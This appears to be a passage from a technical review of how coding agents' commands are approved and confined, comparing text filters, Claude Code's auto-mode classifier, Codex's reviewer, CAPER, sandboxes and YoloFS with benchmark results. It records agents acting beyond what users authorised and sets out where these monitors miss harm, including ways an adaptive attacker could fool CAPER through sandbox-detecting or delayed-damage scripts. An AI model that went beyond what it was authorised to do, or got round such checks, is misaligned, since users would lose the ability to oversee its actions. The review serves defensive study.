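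None of these tests measures opacity, because each command is labeled without reference to a particular project. CARE's main test counts `pip install -r requirements.txt` as safe, although the command installs whatever packages a project file lists, and one of them could be malicious. When Wu and colleagues hid destructive code inside the tools that commands invoke, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm with CARE in place, compared with 71.6% with no approver.

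### Whether a filter can be complete

The argument that no text filter can catch everything has four premises:

1. A text filter decides from the command, perhaps with a few facts about the paths it names.
2. The effect also depends on the invoked code and the state of the machine, so the same text can be harmless in one workspace and destructive in another.
3. Programming requires such commands constantly, because builds, tests and project scripts all run code that the command only names.
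4. A filter that blocked all of these commands would make the agent useless for programming.

If all four are true, any filter that people are willing to use will let some harm through.

A checker that also read the Makefile could tell the two workspaces apart, though it would no longer be a text filter. It is hard to decide how much code the checker should read, because a Makefile can call a script that loads a package that runs a compiled program, and any of these can download more code while running. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it will ever delete a file, even when all the code is available. A checker that reads code can still settle many ordinary cases.

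Filters also miss commands whose effects are clear from the text. A blocklist has to cover every way of producing an effect, and the shell gives access to entire programming languages. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 blocklists and found that, in every group of projects they compared, more than 44% of the lists omitted commands that could do what the lists were meant to prevent. A filter can also interpret a command differently from the shell. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93 that let specially written commands pass its check for read-only commands, although reliable attacks required planting text in the agent's prompt.

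Filters can be worth having even if they are incomplete. Most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues compiled involved no attacker, and there is no reason for an agent's mistaken command to be disguised. The November and December tilde commands named the home directory openly, and a rule against deleting it could have stopped both. Checking commands also has little effect on how many tasks an agent completes. On 300 everyday shell tasks, the agent that Liu and colleagues tested solved 57.0% with CARE and 57.3% without it, and CARE blocked one command. When the agent had up to five turns per task, it solved 65.3% either way.

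This defence is convincing for rules that deny commands. If a deny rule misses something, the user is no worse off than without it, unless having a filter has made them less careful. An allow rule that matches too much does damage, because it removes an approval prompt the user would otherwise have seen. For example, the Codex prompt for replacing one word includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". A user who chooses it to fix one file won't be asked about later `sed -i` commands, whichever files they change.

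## Approving commands: by a person, by a classifier, by observed effects

When an allow rule removes a prompt, the user loses protection only if they would have caught a harmful command by reading the prompt. To catch one, an approver needs to know what the command will do on this machine and what the user has authorised, since deleting `src/` can be a disaster in one task and the purpose of another. An approval is informed if the approver considers both kinds of information before the command's effects become permanent.

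People usually know what they want, but they often don't know what a command will do, and after enough approval prompts they stop reading them. A classifier doesn't get less accurate as the prompts add up, but its input is usually only text. Wu and colleagues propose running the command first, in an environment they can restore, and then deciding whether to approve it based on what it did.

### People at the prompt

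Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't show that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

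Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people read each new command less closely the more harmless ones they have had to approve.

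Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. The testers had no work of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than developers, but that wouldn't explain why they did worse after more prompts. The commands also looked dangerous, which makes them easier to catch for a classifier that judges text. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

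Many users have removed the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter such as `python`, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex without restrictions.

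These habits are consistent with the 80 reports of automatic approval that Zhong and colleagues counted. They also counted 31 cases of uninformative prompts. More attention would not have helped in some of those cases, because even an alert user can't judge an opaque command.

### What auto mode's classifier receives

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 and made it the default on most subscription plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, that default no longer depends on the plan from version 2.1.283 onward.

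Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets through read-only tools, actions that match the user's narrower allow rules, and edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those edits in git. It suspends rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it processes the same material again and writes out its reasoning before making a final decision. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, but adding the second reduced this to 0.4%.

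For each decision, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages instead, the classifier caught more but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

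If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script because its text is in an earlier tool call. If the script was already in the project, the classifier has only its name, even if the agent has read the file, because Claude Code strips tool results from the classifier's input. The destructive `make clean` from the previous section would therefore look the same to the classifier as a harmless one.

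Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier some facts about the state of the machine. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's git status. Before a push, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These additions help with particular git commands, but they don't show what an unfamiliar script will do.

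When the classifier blocks a command, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the session stops.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

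In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites history on a shared server. Better information about effects would not fix this kind of error.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that could cause this confusion. The 128 prompts cover four maintenance tasks: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. For example, a user might write "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" when the cluster also holds similarly named jobs for other tickets. Fixed rules determine which targets each prompt authorises.

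The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe, typically because they affected a target the user had not authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. Turning auto mode on raised the share of tasks that ended both safely and successfully only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits, which the classifier never received. In one example from the study, the classifier blocks a command to cancel the wrong job, but nothing checks an edit that removes the same job from `jobs.json`. The set-up probably exaggerates this problem, because a real cluster normally keeps its list of jobs on a server, and changing a file in the project would not cancel anything.

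The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did judge. It missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rates with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier was also at a disadvantage because auto mode, by design, did not give it the listings from which the agent chose its targets.

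Anthropic has since reported better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

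Another test, by Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so almost all the attempts would probably have failed without the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode favours the classifier, but users choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different work.

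### Codex's reviewer

Codex has a comparable reviewer, but it examines far fewer actions. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and blocks network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that judges only requests to go beyond those limits. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

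OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of tool calls, which Anthropic removes. If the agent has read a script, the reviewer may have the script's contents, but it may also receive instructions that an attacker planted there. The reviewer can also run read-only commands to look things up, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved, and caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. The approval rate shows that the reviewer seldom interrupts work, but it is weak evidence of good judgement because those users may not have read the prompts. People who tried to mislead the reviewer sometimes succeeded.

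A `make clean` that deletes `src/` would never reach this reviewer, because the project folder is inside the sandbox.

### CAPER

Wu and colleagues built CAPER (short for "consequence-aware permission") to give an approver evidence of what a command does. It handles each shell command in five steps:

1. **Snapshot.** CAPER saves the state of the Docker container in which the agent is working.
2. **Traced run.** The command runs in that container while a program called `strace` records its system calls. The container has no network access, and CAPER withholds the command's output from the agent.
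3. **Report.** CAPER condenses the record into a list of effects: lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network, output, and reads of passwords or other protected files. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. If a process read a file before producing output or trying to send data, the report names that file as a possible source.
4. **Decision.** A language model receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a short reason. Its instructions warn it not to obey any text in the report, and not to take the absence of a recorded network connection as proof of safety.
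5. **Commit or restore.** If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and releases the output, so the command has run only once. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The report has to be short because most system calls, such as those that load a program's standard libraries, are irrelevant to the decision. In the main test, the typical record was 62.5 KB and the typical report 0.9 KB. CAPER caps the report at 8 KB and always includes the number of events left out.

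In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a project script that appeared to check dependencies. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file of passwords, and then tried to connect to the network. The approver blocked it. In another case, the user asked for `make migrate`, which updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. The report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver correctly inferred data loss. The agent then made a backup and ran only the harmless part. Auto mode had allowed the original `make migrate` command.

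Restoring the container cannot undo an effect outside it, so CAPER depends on the network being off or under its control.

### CAPER against six other systems

Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six systems on two sets of tasks. The first set contains the 682 shell-only tasks in SABER, the benchmark of projects with built-in hazards.

The researchers made the other set, YoloFS-Ext, by extending tasks from Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does what it should but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. For example, one script copies a project to a staging folder but also replaces the contents of the source file `src/app.js` with the comment `// removed`. The harmful code is in a script, in a script called by a Makefile, in a longer chain of scripts, or in a compiled program. Every dangerous task has a safe twin with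 the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command is a false block.

Besides CARE and auto mode, the comparison includes three language models that classify requests or commands as safe or unsafe (TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B). The sixth system is YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues that keeps changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash in every row except the second. All figures are percentages.

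| Approver | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | SABER: safely refused | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 57.4 | 9.1 | 71.6 | 17.6 | n/a |
| None, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent | 52.7 | 31.9 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 2.9 | n/a |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 13.6 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 44.7 | 16.9 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
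| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0 | 52.1 | 14.3 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 14.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | n/a |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 18.3 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 20.7 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| CAPER | 6.7 | 48.6 | 19.1 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

On YoloFS-Ext, the approvers that judge text could hardly tell a dangerous task from its harmless twin. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and its harmless counterpart in 3.9% of the twins. Qwen3Guard had no false blocks because it blocked nothing. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless counterparts.

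CAPER's lead on SABER is smaller and uneven. It allowed far fewer information leaks than auto mode (4.3% of those tasks against 18.5%) and far less code tampering (2.6% against 17.5%). But on data-destruction tasks, its harm rate was slightly higher than auto mode's (14.3% against 13.0%). A likely reason is that in many SABER tasks the user's own request causes the harm, so an approver can have clear evidence that the data is gone and still conclude that the user wanted it deleted.

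CAPER also blocked at least one command in more of the SABER tasks, 78.8% compared with 48.6% for auto mode. The agent safely completed 57.4% of the tasks without an approver and 48.6% with CAPER. Many of these blocks were probably right, since SABER's tasks have hazards built in, but the results don't show how often CAPER would interrupt ordinary work.

### Which information made the difference

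Wu and colleagues reran YoloFS-Ext with the same approver model and changed what it received.

| Information given to the approver | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

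To make the predictions, a model read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep. With these predictions, the approver stopped slightly more harm than with observed effects, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked all the twins that used a compiled program, which the predicting model could not read. It also blocked 46.2% of those that used a plain script, even though the model could read every line. Wu and colleagues attribute this to predictions leaving the approver uncertain. If so, a less cautious approver might do better with predictions.

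Surprisingly, the approver did better when it was given only the command and its observed effects than when it was also given the full conversation. Harm occurred in 1 of the 102 tasks without the conversation and in 8 with it. This is probably because of how the researchers built the tasks. The damage always falls on a file unrelated to the request, so an approver can recognise it without knowing much about what the user wants. Where the same deletion could be either requested or disastrous, as in much of SABER, an approver given only the command and its effects would have to guess.

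Observed effects also could not make up for a weak approver. With a less capable model as the approver, observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Each system ran each task once, so the results don't show how much they would vary between runs. The SABER rates also leave out tasks that lacked a final verdict for any of the systems sharing the same agent. The published percentages imply that about 580 of the 682 tasks remained, including only 47 of the 84 about destroying files.

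The fairest comparison of CAPER and auto mode is inside Claude Code, where both used the same harness, agent and approver model. On SABER, the harm rate was 10.0% with CAPER (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 12.7%) and 14.8% with auto mode (12.2% to 18.0%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the intervals overlap slightly, but the true gap could be small. On YoloFS-Ext, the gap was clearly large, with rates of 6.9% and 62.7%.

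For this comparison, the researchers replaced Anthropic's classifier model with gpt-5.6-luna and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The results are therefore better evidence about auto mode's rules and the information its classifier receives than about the product Anthropic's customers use.

YoloFS is at a greater disadvantage because Zhong and colleagues designed it for a person to review the accumulated changes before they reach the real files, and Wu and colleagues judged the changes before that review. The 35.3% is the share of tasks in which the agent left damage for the user to find, and a user who rejected the changes would have lost nothing. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. It is unknown how many of the damaged results a person would catch. The approval experiment gives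 little reason for optimism, although reviewing a list of changes once differs from answering fifty prompts.

Wu and colleagues also changed SABER's rules for recognising harm after finding false alarms in their own runs. CAPER had a lower harm rate than auto mode under the original rules too (9.0% versus 16.0%), so the change did not create its lead.

Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows how CAPER works. Such an attacker could write a script that does nothing harmful when it detects the sandbox, or one that does damage only on a later run. They could also spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless, or plant text in a file that the report might pass on to the approver. The low harm rates therefore apply only to mistakes and to attackers who have not adapted to CAPER.

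CAPER is fast enough to use. The approver typically took 3.2 seconds, and the snapshot and tracing added about half a second to an allowed command. Network access is the bigger practical obstacle, because programmers need it to install packages. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing access to trusted package sites or sending traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder.

### One harmful command in a thousand

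CARE's false blocks would already outnumber its correct ones if 1 command in 100 were harmful, and for any approver the balance gets worse as harm becomes rarer. If *p* is the share of commands that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful commands that the approver catches and *b* the share of harmless commands that it blocks, then:

false blocks per harmful command stopped = *b*(1 − *p*) / (*c* × *p*)

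Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, though nobody has measured the real figure. Then out of 100,000 commands, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless.

| Approver | Harmful commands stopped | Harmless commands blocked | False blocks per harmful command stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, quick verdict only | 93 | 8,492 | 91 |
| Auto mode, both steps | 83 | 400 | 5 |
| CARE | 76 | 899 | 12 |
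| CAPER | 84 | 999 | 12 |

Each row uses rates from a different test, so the approvers cannot be ranked from this table. Auto mode's rates come from real work at Anthropic, CARE's from its main test, and CAPER's from YoloFS-Ext. CAPER's row is especially uncertain because its false-block rate is based on only 102 twins, one of which CAPER blocked. The confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.2% to 5.3%, which means about 2 to 63 false blocks for each harmful command stopped.

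Auto mode's second look is worthwhile here, since it lets through 10 more of the harmful commands but avoids about 8,000 false blocks. A false block also causes fairly little disruption when a program makes it. Anthropic says the agent usually needs only a single retry, in which it reads the reason and tries another way.

Asking a person about every command takes much more effort, because they would have to answer 100,000 prompts. They would stop about 14 of the 100 harmful commands at the testers' average rate, and about 5 at the rate of testers who had already answered 50 prompts.

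## Confining what a command can reach

Every approver tested so far lets some harmful commands run. Confinement limits how much damage those commands can do. The user or the harness chooses a set of files, network addresses and other resources, *R*, and the operating system refuses any request that goes beyond it. In the notation used earlier, confinement to *R* means that

f(command, code, state) ⊆ *R*

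whatever the command, the code and the state are. (The symbol ⊆ means that all the effects fall within *R*.) Nobody has to predict what a command will do, so confinement works as well on opaque commands as on clear ones.

A sandbox that lets commands change files only in the project folder doesn't prevent unwanted changes inside that folder, because it doesn't take into account what the user asked for. If the recipe behind `make clean` tries to delete the user's photographs, the kernel blocks the deletion, but the recipe can still delete `src/`, which is part of the project. In the December accident, where the agent ran `rm -rf` on the home directory, this sandbox would have saved the family photographs and the keychain. But project folders are usually inside the home directory, so the command could still have emptied the project.

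### What each mechanism restricts

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program give up some of its own rights. Before starting a command, the harness lists the directories that the command may read or change. The kernel then blocks access to everything else for the command and any process it starts. The command otherwise runs on the user's ordinary system, with the same kernel and file paths. Zhong and colleagues point out that a process under Landlock can add restrictions but can't remove them, so a harness that wants to allow one more folder has to restart the command.

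Bubblewrap, a small Linux program, gives a command its own view of the filesystem. The harness chooses which directories to include and whether each is writable or read-only. Directories it leaves out are invisible to the command. Bubblewrap can also cut the command off from the computer's network connections. The command still shares the host's kernel and any directories the harness included.

The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. It checks a process's requests against a list of permitted operations. The process otherwise uses the same files and kernel as other processes on the Mac.

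Blocking the network entirely would stop an agent from installing packages, so Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved hosts. By default, the proxy checks the host's name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't tell whether a command is downloading data from an approved host or uploading data to it. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coarser control earlier, in which the user would either allow a command's network requests or block them all.

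A container shares the host computer's kernel but has its own copy of the system files, so a command can wreck `/usr` inside it without affecting the host's. Docker Sandboxes goes further by running the whole agent in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine. Either way, the agent can still change any host folder that the user mounts (makes available) inside the container or microVM. According to @IT's summary of Docker's claims, `~` inside the microVM refers to the mounted project, so a command that deletes the home directory destroys only the project. By default, Docker also blocks mounting the folders that usually hold credentials, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`.

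Stronger separation can add little delay. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that combines Landlock with seccomp, a kernel filter for system calls, and reports that it adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start time in a preliminary test. The sandbox can also withdraw network access while a program is running, for example after setup and before the program runs untrusted code.

### What the harnesses do by default

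Zhong and colleagues compared how the main harnesses protected files by default in March 2026:

| Harness, March 2026 | File tools inside the project | File tools elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | Off by default (Bubblewrap) |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse to write | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
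| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | Off by default (Docker) |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | Off by default (Bubblewrap) |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside the sandbox. The comparison doesn't cover network access, which Codex blocks by default.

The Claude Code row is partly out of date. Since auto mode became the default in August, Claude Code normally lets the agent edit files in the project without asking. The shell sandbox was still off by default in October 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation. When it is on, commands can change files in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. The list of approved network hosts starts empty. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time a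 command needs a new host. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them along with the command, and an approval lasts only until that command ends.

Even inside the project, the sandbox blocks commands from writing to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and hooks, because a command that could edit those files could give itself more access.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox does not guarantee that every command runs in it. If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox, and it has no sandbox for native Windows. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. The user decides whether to allow this in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has an allow rule that matches the command, it runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users and organisations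 can turn these fallbacks off, and some organisations probably should, but then a command that can't work in the sandbox can't run unless someone has listed it as an exception.

### Too tight or too loose

A sandbox that protects the user's files and credentials often blocks ordinary work, and loosening it enough to allow that work leaves many of them exposed. Zhong and colleagues call this problem "sandbox misfit", and it accounts for the 41 sandbox failures among their 290 reports. In some, the sandbox blocked test suites, builds or access to the GPU. In others, the agent deleted project files that the sandbox let it change, or leaked credentials that the user had shared with the sandbox.

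Network limits cause similar trouble. In Claude Code's sandbox, `npm` and `git` over HTTPS can connect through the proxy once the user has approved the host. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers don't use the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an approved host.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much restrictions cost. They ran twelve models, each in a coding harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each model attempted each task three times under each of three policies:

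- With no restrictions, the agent ran as root, the account that can change anything on the machine.
- Under the middle policy, it ran as an ordinary user but still had open access to files and the network.
- Under the strict policy, it also could not change system files, gain extra rights or contact any site outside a list of 205 that developers commonly use, plus the harness vendor's own.

Under the strict policy, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

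On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. When agents failed, they usually ran out of time or delivered wrong solutions, and they rarely gave up early. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that the extra cost nearly always came from workarounds, such as compiling tools from source when the agent could not install them. On one of the two tasks, the agent succeeded about as often as before, but the typical run cost almost three times as much.

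A sandbox would probably lower success rates less on a programmer's laptop than these figures suggest. Of the 7.4 points lost on the 82 tasks, 5.6 were already lost under the middle policy, which only stopped the agent from running as root. An agent on a laptop normally runs under the user's own account anyway, so the remaining 1.8 points are the more relevant figure. The agents also had no warning of the restrictions and saw only unexplained errors, whereas Codex describes its sandbox to the model and Claude Code reports which host it blocked. On the other hand, the list of 205 allowed sites is much more permissive than Claude Code's empty one. Davidovich and colleagues did not test how much harm the restrictions would prevent.

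Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that sandboxes also reduce how often users are asked to approve commands, because the operating system limits what those commands can do. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, about 93% of Codex's actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

With the remaining commands, the effects are again hidden from the user. Zhong and colleagues tested Codex on eleven routine-looking commands that did hidden damage. Codex tried them in its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked to run them outside. The prompt showed the user the command but not the damage it would do. A user who says yes removes every limit on the command, even if it needed access to only one more folder. After enough of these requests, some users turn the sandbox off.

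### Permission by path

Part of the difficulty is that someone has to choose *R* before the work begins. What an agent needs depends on the task, and neither the user nor the harness can list every necessary file in advance. At launch, Docker and Bubblewrap fix which paths a command can reach, so adding one means rebuilding the container or restarting the sandbox.

YoloFS, the experimental filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, lets the user decide when a command actually tries to open a file. Each path has one of five policies:

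| Policy | Reading and running | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| write-ask | Allowed | Asks the user |
| read-only | Allowed | Refused |
| ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| deny | Refused | Refused |

A path without its own policy inherits the policy of the nearest folder above it that has one. A user could set the home directory to "ask", a folder of reference data inside it to "read-only" and `~/.ssh` to "deny". A new file in the data folder would then be read-only without needing its own rule.

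The malicious package described at the start has a build script that reads the user's private key during `cargo build`. With YoloFS, the build starts without a prompt. When the script tries to open `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, YoloFS pauses the part of the program that made the request and shows the user the path, the type of access and the name of the process. The program continues from the same point if the user allows the access, and gets an error if the user refuses or doesn't answer in time. The user can also turn the answer into a rule, which takes effect at the next access and carries over to later sessions. YoloFS accepts answers and rules only from the user, so the agent can't approve its own requests.

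Deciding whether to let a program read a private key is much easier than deciding whether to allow `cargo build`. The decision is also easier to reuse. Unlike the "don't ask again" rule for `sed -i`, a rule for a path covers only that path, whichever program opens it.

Zhong and colleagues used 112 routine tasks to test how often this design interrupts users. Each task was a single file operation, such as reading, copying or deleting, on a path that was inside the project, outside it or reached through a link. A script played the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could.

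| Configuration | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code. Most of the reduction came from tasks inside the project, where there were no prompts with YoloFS and 0.8 per task with Claude Code alone. Outside the project, the difference was small (0.9 with YoloFS and 1.1 without). YoloFS can give the agent access to project files without prompting because it stages changes until the user reviews them. The count excludes that final review, so some of the user's work is only postponed, though reviewing one list should take less effort than answering many prompts.

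Codex interrupted the user as rarely as YoloFS did. However, approving a request in Codex lets the whole command run outside the sandbox, while approving one in YoloFS allows access to only one path. Codex also made more tool calls because it often had to run a command twice.

The comparison with Claude Code is less relevant now. The researchers used version 2.1.45, from before auto mode became the default, and a classifier now makes many of the decisions that the script made in the test. The tasks were also very simple. A real build can open thousands of files. A rule for a folder would cover many of them at once, but the test doesn't show how many permission questions would remain. It also doesn't show whether people answer these questions well, since the script approved every request.

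YoloFS also runs only on Linux, and it controls only files. It can't protect a password in an environment variable, which a program can read without opening a file.

### Giving the agent weaker credentials

Path rules work well for a private key that the agent never needs. They are less useful if the agent has to upload code, because then some program must be able to use the key.

Claude Code's sandbox can mask a credential instead of blocking it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value on requests to hosts that the user has approved for that credential. If the command prints the credential to a log, the log contains only the placeholder. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap, and decryption is still an experimental feature. On macOS, masking works for environment variables, but Claude Code blocks masked files altogether. The user also has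 to list each credential, because Claude Code has no built-in list.

Masking makes a credential harder to steal, but a command can still use it for anything the approved host accepts. If a token (text that a program presents in place of a password) permits deleting a database, a command can still delete the database using a masked copy. Preventing that requires a token without that permission.

Confining what a command can reach applies the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. The principle is that a program should have only the rights it needs for its job. An agent's job changes with every request. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends limiting an agent's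 rights to its current task and adjusting them as the task changes.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests giving the agent no lasting credentials and having a separate service issue a short-lived one for each operation. An agent assigned to fix a failing test, for example, would not receive permission to change the system that builds and releases the software. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this protection should hold up as agents become more capable, because even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

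The argument is sound for credentials that the service withholds, but someone still has to decide which ones to issue, and people do this badly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more rights than they needed. Organisations usually assign rights by role because working them out for every task would take too long.

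A language model could work out which permissions a task needs from the text of the request, but current models are unreliable at this. The AuthBench benchmark asks models to write the smallest set of permissions that would let an agent finish a task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that leading models on this benchmark leave out access the task needs and also grant access it doesn't need. Telling a model to be stricter would reduce the unneeded access, but the model would also leave out more of what the task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) similarly concludes from research on this question that the problem is not one of finding the right point between cautious and permissive.

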